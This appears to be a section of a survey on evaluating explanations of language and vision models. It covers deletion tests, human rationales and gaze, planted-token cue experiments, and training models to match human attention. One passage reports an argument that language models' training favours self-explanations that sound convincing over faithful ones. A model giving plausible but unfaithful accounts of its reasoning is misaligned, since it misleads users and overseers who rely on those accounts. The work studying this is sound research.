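The most common direct checks delete words and measure how the model's confidence changes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still presents ERASER's two checks, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as tests of faithfulness. Both measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls from its value on the full text. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the explanation's words are deleted, so a high score means that the model needed them. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words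 are kept, so a low score means that they were nearly enough for the prediction.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, changed the definitions so that high values are good in both tests. They subtract the drop for sufficiency from 1 and count any rise in confidence as a drop of 0:

Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without rationale))

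Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on the full text, 0.80 on the rationale alone, 0.85 on the text without the rationale and 0.70 on an empty input. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.85, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. The rationale seems nearly enough for the prediction but hardly necessary.

This impression is misleading because the model is already 70 per cent confident without any text. Even an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.75, and removing the whole text gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.25. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both values to the range possible for the model. Normalised sufficiency is (0.85 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.40, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.40. The rationale alone provides 40 per cent of the confidence that the full text adds, and removing the rationale loses the same share.

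### Human rationales often fail the tests

Deletion tests can be applied to any selection of words, including those that people mark or those they look at longest, as in Brandl and colleagues' input-reduction test. Carton and colleagues applied them to human rationales from six datasets. Four came from ERASER (movie reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI). The others were SST, which contains film-review snippets, and WikiAttack, which contains Wikipedia comments in which people had marked personal attacks. The models tested were logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees; LSTMs; and RoBERTa.

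Human rationales often scored poorly. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the simpler models.

Part of this pattern may come from the models' confidence, because the comparison used unnormalised scores. Suppose a weak model is 60 per cent confident on the full text and 55 per cent on an empty one. Any rationale that leaves its confidence within this range has a sufficiency of at least 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of at most 0.05. If RoBERTa is 99 per cent confident on the full text and 80 per cent on the rationale, its sufficiency is 0.81, but this lower value does not necessarily mean that RoBERTa relies less on what people marked.

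Individual texts show other reasons why human rationales can score poorly. One FEVER claim says that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997. The human rationale left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, people had marked only one. Removing it hardly affected the model's prediction because the other insult remained, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. The marked insult was good evidence for a reader, but a phrase cannot score well on this test when another phrase is enough for the same prediction.

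A human rationale can also score poorly because of a flaw in the model. In an e-SNLI pair about a man on a couch, people marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Removing these words changed the model's prediction (comprehensiveness 0.999), but the two words alone were not enough for the model to make that prediction (sufficiency 0.002). Carton and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned the rule that connects the two words.

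### What the tests get wrong

A comment without a personal attack has nothing to mark, so its rationale is often empty. One such empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 because the model predicts no attack by default. Normalisation corrects for this default and greatly lowers the sufficiency of rationales for harmless comments.

Deleting words produces texts unlike those the model was trained on, so a drop in confidence can come from the missing evidence or from the unfamiliar input. To separate the two, Carton and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, the retrained model classified rationales more accurately than the RoBERTa trained on full texts did, so part of the rationales' apparent insufficiency came from the unfamiliar input. However, because the retrained model is a different model, its success does not show what the original relied on.

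Confidence and accuracy can also change in opposite directions. Human rationales from MultiRC had an average sufficiency of 0.85, so RoBERTa was less confident when given only the rationales than when given the full text, but its answers were more accurate. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same and accuracy fell. The scores kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, by enough to change the result of a close comparison between two explanation methods.

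A rationale that contains the entire text passes both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests perfectly. To detect such padding, Carton and colleagues removed a growing random share of the words from each human rationale and repeated the tests. If sufficiency falls slowly, many of the words were irrelevant or repeated the same evidence. Comprehensiveness helps to distinguish these cases. It falls slowly when irrelevant words move from the rationale back into the remaining text, because they restore little of the model's confidence, but fast when repeated evidence moves back, because the model quickly recovers its prediction.

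The rationales for movie reviews, SST and WikiAttack contained much repeated evidence. A film review, for example, usually has several phrases that express the same opinion. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the marked words or sentences tended to depend on one another, so deleting a single word from an e-SNLI rationale can make it useless.

### Different winners on the same data

ERASER applied agreement scores and deletion tests to the same attributions. For the deletion tests, DeYoung and colleagues removed or kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaged the results. They used the original definition of sufficiency, in which lower values are better. On the movie reviews, the results were:

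| Token scores | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention agrees best with people but has the lowest comprehensiveness, while LIME agrees least and has the highest comprehensiveness. Their sufficiency is almost equal. Someone who chose a method by its agreement with people would pick attention, although removing the words that LIME ranks highest affects the classifier more.

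LIME has higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, including the movie reviews, although attention agrees better with people on five of them. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention hurts the prediction more than keeping random words (a sufficiency of 0.583 compared with 0.487).

The deletion tests may favour LIME because its scores also come from deleting words, so LIME's lead does not prove that it describes the classifier better in general. Agreement with people still cannot replace a deletion test, because the two often favour different methods.

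### Planted cues

Deletion tests don't reveal the correct attribution, so Bastings and colleagues chose certain words and made models rely on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such an experiment provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which human rationales alone cannot provide.

They used three datasets with two labels each: short film-review sentences (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that are toxic or harmless. To each dataset they added copies of some of its texts, with artificial tokens inserted in random places. The copies amounted to 20 per cent of the dataset's original size, and the tokens alone determined their labels. In the simplest version, "#0" meant one label and "#1" the other. In another, these tokens determined the label only if another special token was present. In the last, both tokens appeared and their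 order determined the label.

For the two-token cues, the researchers also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so a model could not learn these cues from one token alone and the tokens did not mark a text as artificial.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models relied on the cues. Every model trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new texts with planted tokens. Models trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent on these texts, which is chance, so the label could not have been predicted from anything else in them. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at ordinary test results would have been unlikely to notice the cue.

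The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for SST2. The top means the first token for the single-token cue and the first two tokens for the other cues. SST2 texts have about 20 tokens, so random scores would rank a single planted token first about one time in twenty.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
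|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For these figures, integrated gradients started from a text of mask tokens (for BERT) or unknown-word tokens (for the LSTM), and LIME used 3,000 altered versions of each text.

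The best method depended on the model. For BERT, the length of the gradient vector found nearly every planted token, with a lowest score of 0.87 on any dataset. For the LSTM, it usually found only about half the tokens of a two-token cue. Gradient times input found every planted token for the LSTM when the cue was a single token, but missed most of these tokens for BERT.

A small change in the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient assigns each token a vector of positive and negative numbers, which can cancel if the vector is reduced to its mean but not if it is reduced to its length. Bastings and colleagues cite another study that found a single planted token in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. They attribute this low rate to the study's use of the mean, which earlier work had recommended.

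Agreement with people would have been a bad way to rank these methods. No annotator would mark "#1" as a reason to call a film review positive. If an annotator marks one word of the review, a method that correctly puts "#1" first gets an F1 of 0, while a method that misses it and picks "superb" can get an F1 of 1.

The result also matters for the comparisons with human rationales and gaze described earlier, several of which used gradient times input on transformers. If the method often misses the decisive token in BERT, low agreement between its explanations and people may be weak evidence about what a similar model relied on.

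Planted tokens are easier to detect than most real cues, because they never occur in ordinary text and determine the label completely. A real model may combine many weak cues, or use the overlap between two sentences, which no single highlighted word can show. Success on planted tokens is therefore a minimum requirement for a method. Bastings and colleagues also used only English texts, two kinds of model and a single training run for each result, so the rankings in the table may not hold for current language models.

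### People may not know their own reasons

People's explanations of their own choices can also be unfaithful. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, reviews psychological research on how people explain their choices. People may have no direct access to the processes that shaped a judgement. In some experiments, they gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

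An annotator may recognise a hateful post at once and only afterwards look for words to justify the label. The marked words can be good reasons for the label without being what led the annotator to it. When a model's explanation matches these words, both may reflect the same idea of a good reason without showing how the annotator or the model reached the label.

People also give reasons for different purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists these purposes and considers the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. A person who wants to persuade selects the words most likely to convince others. Language models may do something similar. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours self-explanations that sound convincing over faithful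 ones.

Researchers can at least test whether marked evidence is enough for other people, as the Dresden researchers did with fragments of photographs. This can show that the evidence is useful, but not that the person who marked it used it. Sen and colleagues ask whether the same person would mark the same words twice. If not, researchers cannot expect a model to match any one set of marks closely.

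### How readers misjudge highlights

In some studies, people judge an explanation instead of marking the text themselves. Their judgments depend partly on features of the text that have nothing to do with the explanation. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews each, with every word highlighted in a random shade of red. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each review had been to the model. Because the shades were random, any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the readers.

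The shade of the highlight had by far the largest effect on the 7,442 ratings analysed, so people used the highlights. But their ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed their own view of the review with what the highlights showed. One worker gave a full stop only 3 out of 7 although it was red, saying it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

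The effect of word length also appeared among 25 German speakers who read sentences for a fact-checking task, and among 60 people who saw real attributions from integrated gradients. The effect of emotional meaning is less certain because it did not appear with the real attributions. Schuff and colleagues could remove the effect of word length by showing importance as bars instead of coloured backgrounds.

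Even a faithful explanation can give readers a wrong idea of the model. If a classifier relies on punctuation and the explanation shows this correctly, readers may discount the explanation because punctuation seems unimportant to them. If they were asked to rate it, the method would then get a low score for an accurate result.

### Why marks should come first

Models can also influence people's judgments. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). People rated each answer after reading an argument by GPT-4o for it, an argument against it, or both. The researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones from people who had read no argument.

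| Change in average rating | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for, social questions | −0.26 | +0.47 |
| Argument for, general questions | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Argument against, social questions | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| Argument against, general questions | −1.08 | −0.45 |

Arguments against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a point, although these were everyday questions that people could answer without help. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change. On the social questions, the overall shift from arguments in favour was not quite significant (p = 0.069).

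These arguments were about answers, not highlighted words, so the size of the effect may differ for rationales. A more direct reason for concern is that there were signs of bias in the study of automatic annotation suggestions. Suppose an annotator marks four words and a model highlights four, but only one word is in both sets. Their F1 is 0.25. If the annotator sees the highlights first and also marks two of the model's other words, the F1 rises to 0.60, although neither the model nor its explanation has improved.

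Researchers cannot subtract this influence afterwards, because it varies between people and, as the ratings of correct answers show, may not push them towards the model's view. People should therefore finish their marks before they see the explanation, and preferably before they see the model's answer. If they also rate the explanation, they should do so last.

### Whether agreement helps people who use a model

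An explanation could help users predict what the model will do or notice its mistakes. Its agreement with people is at best an indirect measure of whether it does either.

Researchers can test an explanation by showing it to people with the input and asking them to guess the model's output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant that tests whether an explanation lets people predict the model's behaviour in other cases. The planted token shows why an explanation that agrees with human judgement may not help people predict the model. Highlighting "superb" agrees better with people, but it leads a user to expect, wrongly, that removing the word will change the model's output. The faithful explanation highlights "#1", so the user knows which token to remove to change the output.

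To help users notice mistakes, explanations must look more sensible when the model is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and users accept an answer whenever its explanation looks sensible. If 90 per cent of the explanations for right answers look sensible, and 30 per cent of those for wrong answers do, then 92 per cent of the accepted answers are right. Suppose a new method makes 90 per cent of the explanations for wrong answers look sensible too. The share of all explanations that look sensible rises from 78 to 90 per cent, but the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 80 per cent, the same as if users accepted every answer.

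An average agreement score cannot show whether agreement differs between correct and wrong predictions, especially if researchers calculate it only for correct ones. Sen and colleagues observe that comparisons with human rationales tend to ignore wrong predictions. Reporting agreement separately for each group would show whether it could help users tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Even if it could, the explanations might not be faithful, as with the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

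Direct evidence from users is limited. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that evaluations with experts in real tasks remain rare. Carton and colleagues cite an experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) in which explanations based on attention did not help people detect misclassified toxic comments. The radiologists in the lung CT study by Nady and colleagues became more accurate, but the design could not isolate the effect of the heatmaps. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would have to show people different explanations of the same predictions, vary the explanations' agreement with human marks separately from their faithfulness, and measure how well people then predict or correct the model.

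## What happens when models are trained to match human rationales or gaze

Training lets researchers raise a model's agreement with people deliberately and see what else changes. If the model also becomes more accurate, copes better with unfamiliar data or explains itself more faithfully, the agreement was worth something. Most such experiments add a penalty to the error that training minimises:

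L = L_task + λ × D(a, h)

L_task is the error on the labels, a is the attribution, h is the human signal for the same input, D is the distance between a and h, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, lowering D from 0.5 to 0.1 offsets a rise of up to 0.4 in L_task.

### Satisfying the penalty without using the evidence

A model can satisfy the penalty and still rely on other evidence. Suppose a visual question answering model scores an answer as w₁q + w₂Σaᵢvᵢ, where q represents the question, vᵢ an image region and aᵢ the attention on that region. If the penalty applies only to the attention, the model can match the human map exactly and set w₂ to 0, which removes the image from the score. It then attends to the bananas in every picture but answers "yellow" because the question mentions bananas.

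Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, found a similar problem in practice. Training attention to match human maps did little to stop their model from relying on superficial correlations in the training data. They therefore applied the penalty to gradients, which also depend on the layers after the attention. Their method, HINT, compares how the gradients and the human map rank each pair of regions. If the two rankings disagree, it adds the difference between the pair's gradient scores to the error.

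This penalty can also fall while the regions stay in the wrong order, because shrinking all the gradients to a tenth shrinks the penalty to a tenth. It ranks image regions only against one another, not against the question, so a model that hardly uses the image has a penalty close to zero, and only the task error can make it use the image more.

### Explanations that people prefer

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compares two convolutional networks that classify film reviews. Both represent a review as a weighted sum of its sentence vectors. One network learned the weights from the labels alone. The other also learned to predict which sentences annotators had marked, and used the predicted probabilities as weights.

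Online workers saw two copies of each review, each with one network's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. Across the 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly, they preferred the network trained on rationales in 43 per cent of cases and the network trained without them in 20 per cent, and rated the two equal in the rest. The network trained without rationales often gave the most weight to sentences about the plot, while the one trained on rationales gave the most weight to opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

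Accuracy was 90.0 per cent with rationales and 88.5 per cent without, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200. Strout and colleagues had picked the best of several training runs for each network. They did not test faithfulness.

When both networks misclassified a review, the network trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while the other network more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. Strout and colleagues consider these cases too few for a conclusion. If the pattern holds, the explanations that people prefer would make mistakes harder to notice.

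*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) adds faithfulness to the training goal. One network selects the most important words, and a second, the classifier, predicts the label. The loss includes the task error, a penalty for missing the words people marked, and penalties for poor sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness penalties also train the classifier, so they push it to depend on the selected words.

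Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report that their method improves on earlier ones in accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness. A score combining all three was 11 per cent higher on e-SNLI and 3 per cent higher on CoS-E. But they measure faithfulness with the same kind of deletion test that the model was trained on, so the improvement in faithfulness may not carry over to other tests, such as planted cues.

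### Gaze from readers with a question

Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded the gaze of 269 people as they read paragraphs from newspaper articles and answered multiple-choice questions. Some saw the question before the paragraph and others only afterwards. Those who knew the question looked longer at the words needed to answer it than at other words. Those who did not know it looked at these words slightly less.

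The researchers then trained RoBERTa to answer the questions and predict each word's share of reading time. The loss was (1 − α)L_QA + αL_gaze, where L_gaze = −Σ RT(w) log RT_pred(w) compares the human shares with the predicted ones. They also trained it with other signals in place of gaze from readers who knew the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new articles. Two of the four models had first trained on RACE, a large set of English exam questions from Chinese schools.

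| Extra signal in training | Base | Large | Base, after RACE | Large, after RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| Similarity of each word to the question | 54.7 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 87.3 |
| Gaze on unrelated texts | 55.9 | 78.2 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| Gaze without the question | 54.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 87.0 |
| Manually marked passage | 54.7 | 80.7 | 70.1 | 86.5 |
| Gaze with the question | 57.1 | 80.5 | 73.1 | 88.0 |

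Training on gaze directed by the question gave better results than training on gaze from ordinary reading in all four comparisons, and better results than training on the manual marks in three, but its lead over the strongest alternatives was not statistically significant. Malmaud and colleagues suggest that gaze may capture differences within the marked passage that are lost when the whole passage is marked evenly.

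Most of the improvement does not depend on gaze from these readers. For the large model without RACE, question-directed gaze added 17.6 percentage points, compared with 16.0 for similarity scores that RoBERTa itself had calculated and 15.3 for gaze on unrelated texts. Learning a second task, whatever it is, evidently helps when there are few questions to train on. A control using random word scores would have shown how much of the gain requires a meaningful signal.

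The gaze prediction is also a separate output, not an attribution. The model can learn to predict where people look and still base its answer on other information, so the higher accuracy does not show that it relies on the words people read longest.

### The control with irrelevant regions

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the most common answers differ between the training and test data, so models that answer from habit score poorly. For example, the most common answer to "What sport …" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing. HINT used human attention maps that Das and colleagues had collected by having people deblur images, which covered about 6 per cent of the training questions. It raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, to 46.7 per cent, the best result at the time. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model had learned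 to base its answers on the regions people use.

Comparing a model trained to match human maps with an untouched model cannot show that the maps themselves improved accuracy. Adding a penalty for departing from the maps also means training the model further, on a subset of the data, with an error term that disturbs what it has learned. Any of these changes could raise accuracy. To isolate the value of the human maps, researchers have to keep the penalty and replace the maps with wrong ones.

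In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) inverted the human maps, so that the model learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. In other runs, they gave every region a random score. The last column shows accuracy on VQAv2, where answers have similar frequencies in the training and test sets.

| Training signal | VQA-CP, training data | VQA-CP, test data | VQAv2, validation data |
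|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random scores | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, new random scores in every round | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Penalty on all answers, no maps | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Human maps raised test accuracy by 8.1 points and inverted maps raised it by 7.9, a difference that was not significant. A second method, which marks regions as influential or not, reached about the same accuracy with relevant regions (49.1 per cent) as with irrelevant ones (49.2 per cent).

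The training column suggests why, since all the penalties made the model worse on its training data. They seem to have weakened its preference for answers that were common there. This helps on VQA-CP, where that preference leads to wrong answers, and hurts on VQAv2, where it is useful. To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the maps and penalised the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong, on a fixed 1 per cent of the training data. The result, in the last row of the table, is slightly better than HINT's.

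With the human maps, for 30 per cent of the model's correct answers, its most influential region was among the three that people considered most relevant. This was a higher share than with inverted or random maps, so agreement rose a little, but without any benefit for accuracy. The experiment does not rule out that human maps can help, because VQA-CP rewards forgetting so strongly that it could hide a smaller benefit.

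### Fixations as steps in an argument

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) include such a control for a current kind of model that reasons about a picture in words and gives the coordinates of what each step refers to. They recorded gaze in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. They used a larger model to turn the fixations into written reasoning, then trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to imitate that reasoning.

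The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards almost entirely for correct answers and no gaze data. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. Agreement measures, in bits, how much better the model's points predict human fixations than a uniform guess does. A value of 1 means each fixation is twice as probable as under a uniform guess. The human ceiling is 1.97.

| Reasoning based on | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy after rewards | Agreement after rewards |
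|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, from the wrong picture | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Selected fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as optional suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |

Imitating every fixation produced the highest agreement before the rewards, but accuracy was no better than with fixations from the wrong picture and far below that of the model trained without gaze. Sarch and colleagues point out that people look back at things partly because their memory is limited, a constraint the model does not share. When the larger model could ignore fixations or add other places, its accuracy was 1.1 points higher than with training without gaze, but this lead disappeared after the rewards.

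Rewarding correct answers, without training for agreement, also raised agreement with people from 0.71 to 0.99 in the model that had never learned from gaze. Agreement and accuracy can therefore correlate across models because learning the task increases agreement, even if increasing agreement does not improve a model's answers.

One benefit of gaze that lasted after training with rewards was more accurate pointing. In the model with optional fixations, 84.1 per cent of points were on or near the object described, compared with 79.8 per cent without gaze. A language model judged the points, and two people agreed with it on 87 to 90 per cent of a sample. More accurate coordinates make the reasoning easier to check, but the model writes them as part of its output, so they are self-explanations and may not show which parts of the picture determined the answer.

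Sarch and colleagues cite several radiology models from 2026 that learn from the order of fixations. The control that uses gaze from the wrong picture would be harder to interpret in medicine, because radiologists look at every chest X-ray in much the same way and gaze from another patient would be nearly correct. If a network learned equally well from that gaze, the radiologists' general routine might still have helped, and only a further control with random regions could rule that out.

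### Predicted gaze in reward models

Developers often tune chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between two responses and then scores new ones. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) gave reward models predicted gaze measures as an additional input. A small network trained on earlier reading studies predicted measures such as total reading time for each token, so nobody's eyes were recorded on the responses themselves. A second small network converted the predictions into vectors that the reward model could process.

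Adding gaze measures to a Llama 3 8B reward model increased the share of pairs in which it scored the response people preferred higher. On one dataset, the share rose from 65.5 per cent to between 68.3 and 71.5 per cent, depending on the gaze measures and how they were added. On another, it rose from 53.3 per cent, little better than guessing, to between 57.9 and 62.4 per cent.

These results do not show that gaze is responsible, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared their models only with the same reward model without the additional input. The converting network has 0.53 million parameters, less than 0.01 per cent of the reward model's, so the added parameters alone are unlikely to explain the results. But one version also lengthens the input with a second sequence of vectors, which could change how the model trains regardless of what the vectors contain.

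The gaze predictions are also calculated from the response itself, so they add no new information. They can only make information already in the text easier to use, such as which words are long or rare, or where words begin. One of the two gaze predictors gives a value only to the first token of each word.

*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. Readers take in some text on either side of the word they fixate, and in English they take in more on the right. The researchers therefore spread each predicted reading time over neighbouring tokens and let the reward model learn how far to spread it in each direction. Accuracy with Llama 3 8B rose from 69.2 to 74.8 per cent.

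Spreading the times equally in both directions gave an accuracy of 74.2 per cent, so the asymmetry of human reading added little, if anything. Smoothing may have helped simply by reducing noise in the predictions. Without it, accuracy varied widely between the six training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

Lee and colleagues compared their versions with the earlier gaze method, but not with a reward model that receives only text or one that receives meaningless numbers as well. They also cite a 2025 study by Galliamov and others, in which gaze features made this kind of tuning more efficient without lowering performance. A direct test would keep the rest of the design the same but shuffle the predicted reading times among the words of each response, or replace them with word lengths. If accuracy stayed the same, the improvement would not depend on where people look.
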